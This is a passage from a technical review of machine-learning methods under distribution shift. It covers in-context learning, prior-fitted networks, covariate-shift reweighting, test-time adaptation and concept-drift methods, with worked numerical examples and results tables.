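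Knowing which rule a network applies doesn't always limit its error. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions, its trained transformer still behaves much like a nearest-neighbour rule when the distribution of the prompt and the new input shifts. Such a rule copies the output of the prompt example closest to the new input, and that output may be wrong if even the closest example is far away.

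### Combining familiar functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, studied nonlinear tasks after starting with two families of linear functions of 20 inputs. In one family, every weight could be nonzero, and in the other, only two were nonzero. A transformer trained on an even mixture did about as well on each family as one trained on that family alone, so having to identify the family barely hurt its performance. Transformers trained on only one family did badly on the other.

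They then trained a transformer on straight lines and cosine waves of a single input. It fitted either kind well, but it couldn't fit a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but became erratic when both contributed substantially, in ways that the examples didn't justify.

A designer who expected such sums could write y = ax + b cos(2πωx) and estimate the three unknowns. If the frequency ω were known, this would be a linear regression with two coefficients, and two noiseless examples would usually be enough. The transformer had trained on both parts, but nothing in its training required it to add them. Yadlowsky and colleagues also found that it failed on very high and very low frequencies, which its training data almost never contained.

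In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues report results that fit this pattern. Using a GPT-2 model and synthetic functions, they found that in-context learning on unfamiliar tasks resembled choosing a kind of function seen in pretraining and fitting it to the examples. Such a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the network approximated the posterior badly. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), a transformer handled small additive shifts in the task weights but was sensitive to rescaling them, and the exact posterior mean behaved similarly.

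These experiments with small transformers and numerical tasks show that coverage of the task space matters, but we can't infer from them where the boundary lies for a large language model. As Raventós and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how to divide a language corpus into tasks.

### Networks trained on a written prior

Prior-fitted networks avoid that difficulty. They are in-context learners trained on synthetic datasets generated by a program that a designer writes. The best known is TabPFN, which handles tabular data and is trained largely on tables generated from random causal graphs. At test time it takes the labelled rows of a real table as its prompt and predicts the missing labels. Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that it outperformed many standard methods, including boosted decision trees.

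The explicit structure here is in the simulator, and the network's adaptation is still implicit. The two-term bound can apply to such a network on regression tasks, and the prior and the pretraining error E become easier to examine. Anyone can read the prior's code, and the designer can generate as many new tasks as needed to measure the network's average risk. Subtracting the noise variance from that risk gives an upper limit on E, because even g_π can't predict noise.

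The designer can also extend the guarantee to a wider range of tasks by choosing a different prior. Suppose effects are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 in the simulator and mean 3 in real tasks. Then χ² + 1 is about 8,100. If the simulator instead uses the standard Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often, χ² + 1 is only 9.3. Truncating both priors at a large value to keep R finite barely changes these numbers. For the same R and pretraining error, the first term of the bound is about 30 times smaller with the Cauchy prior. However, small effects become harder to estimate from few examples, because the prior no longer rules out large ones as strongly.

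A prior-fitted network can violate structure that holds exactly in its simulator. If every simulated function is additive, then g_π is additive too, because it is an average of those functions. The same is true of invariance to a symmetry. But the network only approximates g_π, and an average pretraining error of one millionth still allows an error of 1 on one prompt in a million. An additive model is exactly additive on every prompt. For a symmetry, the designer can make the network exactly invariant by averaging its predictions over transformed copies of the data.

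A wrong assumption in the prior does carry over to the network. In the earlier hospital example, an additive prior predicts a stay of 7 days for a patient with both diabetes and an infection. If the true average is 10, as the multiplicative rule predicts, g_π will remain wrong even after the hospital has treated thousands of such patients.

The designer could make half the simulated tables additive and half multiplicative. Labelled patients with both conditions would then show which rule holds. If there are no such patients, and both kinds of table are equally likely to produce the other patients' averages, g_π weights the two rules equally and predicts 8.5 days. Its squared error is 2.25 whichever rule is true, while the additive model's is 0 if the additive rule is true and 9 if the multiplicative rule is.

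## Which approach copes when only the inputs change?

Under covariate shift, P(y|x) stays the same, so a label from the old hospital is still right for a similar patient at the new one. The old records just contain too many patients of some kinds and too few of others. As the two-world example showed, a stable P(y|x) isn't enough for a guarantee. The explicit methods below also assume either a known form for the relation or some overlap between the old inputs and the new ones.

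### Reweighting the old data

Importance weighting corrects for the changed mix of patients by giving each training example the weight w(x), the density of x among new (target) patients divided by its density among old (source) patients. The weighted average loss on old patients then has the same expected value as the ordinary average loss on new ones. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, trace the statistical study of this method to Shimodaira (2000).

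Reweighting the old data to match the new inputs adds noise. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients at the old hospital are over 80, compared with 70% at the new one. The 100 patients over 80 get a weight of 70 each and everyone else gets about 0.3, so those 100 people carry 70% of the total weight. When the weights average 1, a weighted average of n records is roughly as noisy as an ordinary average of n divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.01 × 70² + 0.99 × 0.3², or about 50, so the weighted average of 10,000 records is about as noisy as an ordinary average of 200.

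The mean squared weight equals the chi-squared divergence plus one, and it grows quickly as more inputs shift. For independent normal inputs with variance 1, moving the mean of one input by one standard deviation gives a mean squared weight of 2.7. Moving the means of ten inputs by the same amount gives about 22,000, so 10,000 records would have an effective sample size of less than one.

### When the model needs no correction

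Ge and colleagues proved that a correct parametric model doesn't need weights. They studied maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable and is the same as least squares for linear regression with normal noise. With d independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and noise of variance 1, its excess risk is at most proportional to

(‖α‖² + σ²d)/n

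apart from a logarithmic factor. Here α is the vector of changes in the inputs' means and σ² is their new variance. If ten inputs each move by one standard deviation, the numerator rises from 10 to 20. The shift that made the weights useless therefore only doubles this bound, because all the old patients help to estimate the same coefficients.

They also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor once the sample is large enough. Both results assume that the true relation belongs to the model family.

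When the model can't represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs, the best fit depends on where the inputs lie. For example, suppose the average output for an input x is x², and the inputs are normal with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in training but 1 at test time. The best straight line for the training inputs is flat, y = 1, because the curve rises equally on both sides of zero. The best line for the test inputs is y = 2x. With more training data, an unweighted fit approaches y = 1, while a fit weighted to match the test inputs approaches y = 2x.

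The table gives the approximate squared distance from the true average output at test time, with 10,000 training examples and noise of variance 1.

| Model | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7 | 2.02 |
| Line plus an x² term | 0.00065 | 0.00177 |

Weighting greatly improves the straight line, which is the wrong model, but makes the error of the curve, which is the right model, 2.7 times as large. Even with weights, the line is far worse than the curve. Weighting finds the best model for the new inputs within the designer's chosen family, but it can't add a better model to that family.

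Ge and colleagues argue that their well-specified setting is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any relation. But their theorems also require the data to determine the parameters, a condition that is doubtful for a network where many settings of the weights give the same predictions. They leave such cases to future work.

Even a correct model may lack useful structure. In their logistic regression example, the inputs shift by a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the label. The bound still grows with r², because maximum likelihood has to estimate the zero effect from data. A designer who knew the effect was zero could remove that direction from the model.

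### Relations of unknown shape

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which assumes that the relation is smooth in the sense set by the kernel but not that it has a particular formula. If no weight exceeds B, the excess risk is at most proportional to

(σ²B/n)^(2a/(2a + 1))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise variance and a larger a means a smoother class of functions. The shift has the same effect on this rate as dividing the sample size by B. With a = 1 and B = 10, the bound is about 4.6 times as large as without a shift. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

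The method uses only the limit B, not the individual weights. The designer uses B to decide how much to reduce the ridge penalty. With a = 1 and B = 8, the penalty should be half its usual size. A larger penalty smooths away too much detail where the old data has few patients but the new data has many.

Imposing a true assumption too rigidly can also increase error. Suppose the designer knows the true function's norm, the measure of size that ridge regression penalises, and allows only functions up to that limit. Without a shift, minimising the training error under this constraint gives an error that falls at the best possible rate. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright constructed covariate-shift problems in which the method's error is at least proportional to B³/n², where n is the number of training examples and B bounds the ratio of test to training input density. If B grows as n^(2/3), this error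 never falls to zero, while the error of ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9). In their simulations, the ridge estimate achieved its lower error by having a larger norm than the true function.

Some shifts have no largest weight. If the inputs are normal with variance 0.9 in training and 1 at test time, the weights grow without limit far from zero, but their mean square is only 1.006 because such inputs are rare. The researchers handle these shifts by capping the largest weights in the regression and leaving the rest unchanged. This gives nearly the same rate as before, with the mean squared weight in place of B. If the training variance is 0.5 or less, the mean squared weight is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of analysis to other losses, including those used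 for classification.

If the training data are too sparse to support a prediction, a model can at least assign it more uncertainty. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make a Bayesian model's prior depend on the unlabelled test inputs. They point out that distance from the training data is a poor measure of risk. A classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes can work well far from it, while one trained only on extreme cases may put the boundary in the wrong place.

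### What a trained attention layer gets wrong

An in-context learner doesn't have to extrapolate from the old hospital if its prompt contains labelled patients from the new one, but it can still be wrong if the rule it learned depends on the old inputs. For example, the linear attention layer described earlier multiplies the prompt's average of yᵢxᵢ by a learned matrix A. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that training on noiseless linear regression tasks with long prompts brings A close to the inverse of the training inputs' covariance matrix.

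Suppose a single input x has mean zero and the true relation is y = wx. The average of yᵢxᵢ is w times the average of xᵢ², so dividing by the average of xᵢ² gives w. Least squares computes that divisor from the current prompt, whereas the trained layer always uses the variance of the training inputs.

Suppose a layer trained on inputs of variance 1 receives a prompt with two patients, whose inputs are −2 and 2 and whose outputs are −1 and 1. The average of yᵢxᵢ is 2 and the average of xᵢ² is 4, so least squares gives the true slope, 2/4 = 0.5. The layer divides by the training variance instead and gives 2/1 = 2, four times the true slope. On new patients with the same spread of inputs, its mean squared error is nine times that of always predicting zero. A change of units can cause the same problem. If the training doses were in grams with variance 1, recording the doses in the prompt in milligrams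 would multiply the layer's predictions by a million.

Longer prompts don't help, because they only make the average of yᵢxᵢ more accurate. The layer tolerates a change in the new input alone if the prompt is long and its inputs have their usual distribution, because it has then already found the right slope. It also works for any w, as the previous section explained.

A smaller error remains even without a shift. In one dimension, training on prompts of N examples makes the layer divide by 1 + 2/N instead of 1. With N = 40, its slope is about 5% too small, however long the test prompt is.

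### What varied training repairs

Varying the variance of the inputs during training doesn't fix the linear layer, because it still has to multiply by one fixed number. Suppose each training prompt's input variance v comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best multiplier is then the average of v² divided by the average of v³, which is 2/6, or 1/3. The layer's slope is vw/3, where w is the correct slope, so it is right only when v is 3. Averaged over prompts, its prediction is one third of the correct value.

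Nonlinear transformers did better in the paper's experiments. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on regression with 20 inputs, using either a fixed covariance matrix or a random one for each prompt. The models trained on a fixed covariance handled random ones at the ordinary scale, but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances improved the results at larger scales, but these models still did worse than least squares at nine times the variance. All the models made much larger errors when the test prompt was longer than the training prompts. The researchers suspect that GPT-2's position encoding causes these errors, because training never updates the codes for positions beyond the longest training prompt.

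In one dimension, a designer can fix the linear layer by adding one piece of explicit structure, which divides every input by the prompt's own standard deviation. The inputs then always have variance 1, and with long prompts the layer predicts correctly at any scale, including scales that never occurred in training. In several dimensions, the designer also has to remove the correlations between them.

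### Unlabelled patients as context

A new hospital may have no labelled patients. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2024) proposed in-context risk minimisation for this case. A transformer reads unlabelled inputs from one environment, such as a hospital, and predicts the label of the next input. It learns during training how the inputs in an environment relate to the best prediction rule there, and its weights stay fixed at test time.

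As the context grows without limit, the method's loss in environments seen during training provably approaches that of a model given the environment's identity. The proof assumes that unlabelled inputs reveal everything about the environment that matters for the prediction. With no context, the method matches the best single predictor for the pooled training data.

For new environments, the method assumes two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions. Suppose a blood marker averages 0 in healthy patients and 4 in ill ones at the only training hospital, with equal numbers of each and equal spreads. At a new hospital, the unlabelled records form two clusters, around 3 and 7. A classifier that kept the training hospital's cut-off of 2 would call almost everyone ill. The unlabelled records show that the cut-off should be 5, but not which cluster contains the ill patients. If the higher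 cluster is ill, the healthy and ill averages are (3, 7), a distance of about 4.2 from the training hospital's (0, 4). The reverse labelling, (7, 3), is about 7.1 away, so the method chooses the first.

The theorem says that some in-context algorithm makes the best possible predictions with unlimited context, provided the true labelling is always the closer one in this sense. If ill patients at the new hospital had the lower marker, the algorithm would get nearly every patient wrong. The guarantee therefore relies on a written assumption that rules out this case. It also doesn't prove that training a transformer finds such an algorithm. (This example is a covariate shift only if the hospital counts as an input, because a marker of 3.5 suggests illness at one hospital and health at the other.)

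They tested the method on image datasets in which the test environments were new. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and what changes | Ordinary training | New method, no context | New method, 100 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST: the writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST: the angle | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17: the hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
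| Tiny ImageNet-C: the image corruption | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 |

The gains are only partly evidence for adaptation at test time. On handwriting, all of the gain comes from the context. In tumour detection on Camelyon17, however, the method gains 23 points without any other images from the new hospital, and adding them as context slightly lowers its accuracy. Most of the gain on Tiny ImageNet-C also appears without context. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context teaches the network better features. The architecture alone doesn't explain the gains, since the same kind of transformer trained without context did worse than the ordinary network in the hardest test environment on three of the four datasets.

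### Updating the weights without labels

Test-time adaptation goes further and changes the network itself. Its simplest form changes only the batch normalisation layers, which standardise the network's internal signals by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. It recomputes these two statistics on the test images, much like the repair for the linear attention layer. This helps if the shift mainly changes the mean and spread of the signals.

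Tent, a widely used method, also adjusts the scale and offset that follow this standardisation. It adjusts them to minimise entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For two classes, entropy is highest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5 and zero when it gives one a probability of 1. This relies in effect on the assumption that more confident predictions will also be more accurate.

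A model can minimise entropy by confidently assigning every image to the same class. Suppose a classifier gives three images the scores 1, 1 and −1, where a positive score means "ill", and adaptation can only add the same offset to all three. Entropy falls as scores move away from zero, so raising the offset lowers entropy for the first two images and at first raises it for the third. Total entropy still falls, so the offset rises until the third score is also positive, and raising it further then lowers entropy for all three. This happens whatever the true labels are. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, report that entropy minimisation often ends with the model assigning every image to the same class.

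Results on short tests vary widely. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, Tent with 100 images raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 67.9% to 89.4% but lowered it on Tiny ImageNet-C from 31.7% to 2.1%.

### Collapse on long streams

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when adaptation continues for a long time. They built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption, such as blur or noise, gradually changes into another. They kept the difficulty constant for a model that doesn't adapt, so that a fall in accuracy would come from the adaptation. The table compares accuracy on their medium-difficulty streams with accuracy on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long.

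| Method | Earlier benchmark | Long streams |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA, which learns only from confident and varied predictions, did very well on the earlier benchmark but collapsed on the long streams. CoTTA also collapsed, although it restores a small random share of the weights to their original values at every step. EATA, which adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the original weights, did not collapse. But with a different network, a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on the long streams, below the 42.0% that the same network scored without adaptation.

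RDumb, the researchers' own baseline, uses ETA's loss and resets the whole model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. With 64 images per step, errors can build up over at most 64,000 images. Resetting limits how long damage can last, but not how low accuracy can fall between resets. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that a single reset interval is unlikely to suit every stream. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the model when its predictions appear to have drifted, and reports accuracy 2 to 3 percentage points higher than RDumb's on medium-difficulty streams of a million images.

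### Can a method rule out collapse?

Several recent methods include a defence. Han and colleagues hide progressively more of each image and preserve the order of the resulting entropies, so the model stays less certain about the versions with more hidden. Their evidence that this works is experimental. *ZeroSiam* (2025) adapts a design from self-supervised learning, in which two unequal branches of a network keep the outputs from converging on a constant. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds a recovery scheme to "guarantee a minimum level of stability", but stable predictions can still be inaccurate.

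According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), Duan and colleagues showed in 2025, by proof and experiment, that entropy minimisation can degenerate because the gradients from different images become highly correlated.

Ruling out collapse to a single class is easier than guaranteeing that an update does no harm. An operator can't in general tell from unlabelled images whether accuracy has risen or fallen, for the same reason they can't tell the two worlds apart, but they can test for harm with a small labelled sample. They could keep a frozen copy of the original model, label 600 random images from the current stream, and accept the updated model only if it is at least 10 percentage points more accurate on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, an update that is truly less accurate than the frozen copy would pass this test at most 5% of the time. The operator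 would need fresh labels after further updates or another shift.

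## Which approach copes when the relation itself drifts?

Under concept drift, P(y|x) changes over time, so an old patient's label can be wrong for a new patient with the same features. Reweighting the old records can't correct for this change, and unlabelled patients can't reveal it, as the two-world example showed. A method needs either a law describing how the relation changes or a supply of fresh labels.

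### How much of the past to keep

Suppose a hospital wants to predict next week's average severity of illness. Each week it records the true average plus noise with variance σ², and the true average changes by at most Δ between consecutive weeks. The simplest forecast is the mean of the last w records.

Averaging w records reduces the noise variance to σ²/w. The oldest record is w weeks out of date by next week, so the true averages behind the records differ from next week's by at most Δw. The expected squared error is therefore at most

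σ²/w + (Δw)²

As the window gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. The sum is smallest when w³ = σ²/(2Δ²). With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, that gives a window of about 17 weeks and a bound of about 0.09. A window of 100 weeks has a bound of 1.01, slightly worse than the bound for last week's record alone.

Without drift, more history always helps. With drift, the bound can't go below 0.09 here, even if the hospital has a century of records. The best bound is proportional to (σ²Δ)^(2/3), so if the drift were one eighth as fast, the hospital could use a window four times as long and the bound would fall to a quarter of its value.

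### A law of drift

A designer who knows that severity rises by the same amount every week can fit a straight line through all n records and extend it by one week. This knowledge is explicit structure, with the date as the context. If the rise is in fact constant, the forecast has no bias, and its expected squared error is σ²(4n + 2)/(n(n − 1)), which keeps falling as records accumulate. The table compares this error with that of the 17-week average when the true rise is 0.01 a week and σ = 1.

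| Situation | Average of last 17 weeks | Line through all weeks |
|---|---|---|
| After 17 weeks | 0.067 | 0.257 |
| After 100 weeks | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| After 1,000 weeks | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| After 1,100 weeks, if the rise stopped at week 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.70 |

The line is worse at first because it has to estimate a slope as well as a level. After 1,000 weeks its error is about one seventeenth of the average's. But if the rise stops at week 1,000, the line keeps climbing, and 100 weeks later its forecast is 0.83 too high and the error is still growing. The old trend stops affecting the average after 17 weeks. A more cautious option is to fit the line to only the last 100 weeks. This gives an error of 0.041 while the trend holds, and the old trend stops affecting the forecast 100 weeks after the break.

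Knowing the law of drift can help even when the law doesn't give a direction. If severity takes an independent random step each week, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the steps partly cancel. The best window is then about 173 weeks, with an error of 0.012. A Kalman filter, which uses the assumed law to weight each record, reduces the error to 0.010. The earlier bound of 0.09 is higher because it allows for every step going the same way.

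### Guarantees from a budget of change

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, assume a limit on the total amount of change but no law governing how it happens. Over T rounds with noisy feedback, they measure dynamic regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss from taking the best action in every round.

This is a much harder target than the best single action in hindsight. In their example, the cost of action x is x² for the first half of the rounds and x² − 2x for the second half. The best fixed action is ½, but switching from 0 to 1 halfway through lowers the total cost over T rounds by T/4. A learner with no ordinary regret could therefore still average ¼ more cost per round than an opponent who switches.

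The variation budget V limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in the cost of any action. When the feedback is a noisy gradient, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows as follows:

| Cost functions | No drift | Drift within budget V |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex, such as squared error | log T | √(VT) |

For T = 10,000 and V = 10, with constants set to one, the rates under drift are 1,000 and 316, or 0.1 and 0.03 per round.

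Online gradient descent achieves the convex rate if it is restarted every b rounds, for a suitable b. Regret against the best fixed action is roughly √b within each batch, or T/√b across all T/b batches. Drift within the batches adds at most 2bV in total. Balancing these two terms gives a batch of about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, or 100 in this example. RDumb also restarts at fixed intervals, but it has no labels and so no comparable guarantee.

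If V grows in proportion to T, every method's worst-case regret does too, so the guarantee becomes useless. This happens at the hospital whose testing policy alternates daily, but an analyst who knows that the policy alternates can still use the right weights every day. Besbes and colleagues note that problems studied with Kalman filters typically vary this much too, and that those methods rely on a known form of change. An explicit law of change can therefore give a useful guarantee when a variation budget can't.

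Very different changes can also use up the same amount of the budget. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under Lp,q-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) uses finer measures that count a change for less if it is brief or affects only a small part of the action space. It proves matching upper and lower bounds for smooth, strongly convex cost functions.

### Choosing the window from the data

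The restarting method needs V to set its batch length, just as the window average needs Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removed this requirement for learning from independent labelled examples.

Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. When the window holds r examples, the algorithm compares every candidate classifier's error rate on those examples with its error rate on the latest 2r. If the largest difference is small enough to be noise, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and trains on the latest r examples. It never estimates the drift itself, which is often impossible with a single example from each moment.

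For candidates with VC dimension ν, the excess error is within a constant factor of the best achievable value of

√(ν/r) + (largest drift within the last r examples)

apart from a very slowly growing term. With drift of at most Δ per step, this gives an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), which matches methods that know Δ. (The hospital's bound grew as Δ^(2/3) because it measured squared error.)

Adapting to the data can do better than using a correct limit on the drift. In one of their examples, the labels in two tiny regions flip back and forth, so the distribution moves by Δ at every step, but no past distribution is farther than Δ from the present one. With Δ = 0.001, a method designed for steady drift keeps about 100 samples and has an error of order 0.1. The adaptive window can keep growing, and its error approaches order 0.001.

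They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, given only limits on the drift. But their proof multiplies the statistical error by 21, so with ν = 10 and the other constants set to one, the bound is uninformative until the window exceeds 4,410 examples. The algorithm also requires as input the rate at which the statistical error falls with r. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) instead estimates the statistical error from the data, for the simpler problem of learning the frequencies of discrete outcomes.

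Neither method extrapolates. The theorem concerns the distribution that produced the latest example, and any later change adds to the error. Mazzetto and Upfal mention a refined algorithm by Freund and Mansour (1997) for rapid drift in a constant direction, where the designer again knows something about the law.

### Intervals that correct themselves

Coverage guarantees can survive drift with even weaker assumptions. A standard conformal interval extends either side of a prediction by, for example, the 90th percentile of past errors, and it covers 90% of outcomes if the data's distribution doesn't change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the percentile after every outcome. At round t they use the level 1 − αₜ, and then set

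αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and so widens the next interval. Each hit raises αₜ by 0.0005.

The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the rule makes the interval infinite, so the next outcome can't miss and αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must miss and αₜ falls. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T rounds, it moves by γ times the difference between the target number of misses, αT, and the actual number. Starting from 0.1 with γ = 0.005, it can move by at most 0.905, so the miss rate differs from 10% by at most 0.905/(0.005T).

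For T = 10,000, the general limit is 0.905/50, or about 0.018, so coverage lies between 88.2% and 91.8%. The same argument gives a tighter limit on undercoverage, the more harmful error. αₜ can fall by at most 0.105, so there can be at most 21 more misses than the expected 1,000. For T = 1,000, the general limit is much weaker, at 0.18.

This guarantee holds for any underlying predictor and any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee, because it covers only the average over the stream. Infinite intervals for nine rounds and an empty one in the tenth would also cover exactly 90% of the outcomes. How useful the intervals are depends on the predictor, and the method needs to see every outcome.

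Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive prediction intervals on stock volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed level failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals, measured over two-year periods, stayed close to 90%. They plotted four of the twelve stocks they examined, all cases where the fixed level clearly failed, and report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

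### Combining a structured and an adaptive predictor

A hospital with both a trend model and a recent average can combine their forecasts instead of choosing between them in advance. It can start by giving each predictor a weight of ½ and forecast with the weighted average. After each outcome, it multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−L/2), where L is that predictor's squared error, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Besbes and colleagues cite Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) for an overview of sequential methods like this.

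If all predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the total squared error of the combination exceeds that of the better predictor by at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, however many rounds there are. This holds because e^(−L/2), where L is the squared error in a round, is a concave function of the prediction on this range, so its value for the combination is at least the weighted average of its values for the two predictors. Multiplying these inequalities over all rounds shows that the combination's product is at least half the better predictor's, since each predictor starts with weight ½. Taking logarithms gives the limit of 2 ln 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the excess averages at most 0.00014 per round. For K predictors, the limit is 2 ln K.

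Suppose the trend model has an average error of 0.04 and the recent average has 0.09. After 100 rounds, the trend model has about 92% of the weight. If the trend breaks after 5,000 rounds and the model's error jumps to 0.59, the combination takes about 500 more rounds to move half the weight back to the recent average, because the trend model's total error was 250 lower when the trend broke. The guarantee still holds because it applies to total error, but patients in those 500 rounds get poor predictions.

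Restarting the weights every 100 rounds fixes this. In each batch, the combination's total loss is then at most 1.39 higher than the better predictor's, or about 0.014 per round. None of this helps if both predictors are bad, and the weights can't adjust to a break until labels arrive.

### An in-context learner with a drifting prior

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) builds a model of drift into the training data of a prior-fitted network. Its version of TabPFN's simulator changes the strength of a few randomly chosen links in each causal graph over time. A second random causal model takes the date as input and outputs the changes, so several links can shift together and in nonlinear ways. The network was trained on about 30.7 million tables simulated this way.

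At test time, Drift-Resilient TabPFN reads dated, labelled rows from earlier periods and predicts rows from later periods without any new labels, so it has to extrapolate the drift. Helli and colleagues compared it with ordinary TabPFN, boosted decision trees and other methods on 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets. They gave most of these methods the rows with dates, the rows without dates, or only the rows from the latest period. The table shows the best baseline for each score. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

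| Score on later periods | Drift prior, synthetic data | Best baseline, synthetic data | Drift prior, real data | Best baseline, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.754 | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| ROC AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.062 | 0.083 |

The gains are large on synthetic data and much smaller on real data, where the difference in ROC AUC is well within the margin of error. Helli and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger shifts in the synthetic datasets and partly to the greater complexity of real shifts. On held-out rows from the training periods of the real datasets, the drift prior was slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN (0.814 against 0.822). Removing the special encoding of dates showed that most of the gain comes from the prior.

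These results come with no guarantee about future periods. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that sparse changes in causal links may not describe all real data. The two-term bound for in-context learning doesn't cover prompts from earlier periods either.

### Foundation models on live data

When labels keep arriving, an in-context learner can also adapt by replacing the examples in its prompt. *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (Lourenço, Gama and Xing, 2025) reported that TabPFN with a sliding memory consistently beat ensembles of incremental decision trees. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader comparison on five real and four synthetic streams, with each method predicting an example before seeing its label. The in-context models below keep only the most recent labelled examples.

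| Method | Mean accuracy | Milliseconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 86.9% | 167 |
| TabICL v2 | 86.0% | 58 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 83.8% | 599 |
| EvoAutoML (evolves a set of models) | 81.0% | 37 |
| TabPFN v1 | 80.5% | 103 |
| Streaming Random Patches (trees) | 80.3% | 8 |
| Adaptive Random Forest (trees) | 79.1% | 6 |

The drift prior gave Drift-Resilient TabPFN a 3.3-point gain over TabPFN v1, which has the same size and architecture, but most of the gain came from three of the nine streams. TabICL v2, which has only slightly more parameters and no drift prior, did better than both, so general improvements to the network and its training helped more than the drift prior did. Drift-Resilient TabPFN came first only on the stream with abrupt drift, and narrowly. TabPFN v1 was barely ahead of the best tree ensemble, which makes the earlier result look less general.

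The window trade-off appears in these experiments too. On the abrupt-drift stream, TabICL's accuracy rose from 92.1% with 100 examples to 93.8% with 500, then fell to 93.5% with 1,000. On a weather stream, accuracy was still rising at 1,000. More elaborate rules for choosing which examples to keep made almost no difference when labels arrived immediately.

Fresh labels matter much more. On a stream of smart-meter data, TabICL's accuracy was 90.6% with its examples updated at every step, but only 71.0% with updates every 1,000 steps. When labels arrived late, the in-context models lost about as much accuracy as the strongest tree ensembles, though TabFM still had the highest average. Tree ensembles overtook TabFM in places, such as a late segment of the abrupt-drift stream where successive labels were strongly correlated.

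Evidence on pretrained time-series forecasters is more mixed. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that their accuracy without further training depends heavily on how closely the new series resemble the pretraining data. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in recent benchmarks, they are competitive with carefully tuned specialised models but don't surpass them, and do worse than statistical methods on irregular series. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores models on values that don't exist yet when the models make their forecasts, so those values can't have leaked into the pretraining data. It reports that the models generalise well but rank very differently than they do on fixed historical tests.

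### Which models of students aged best?

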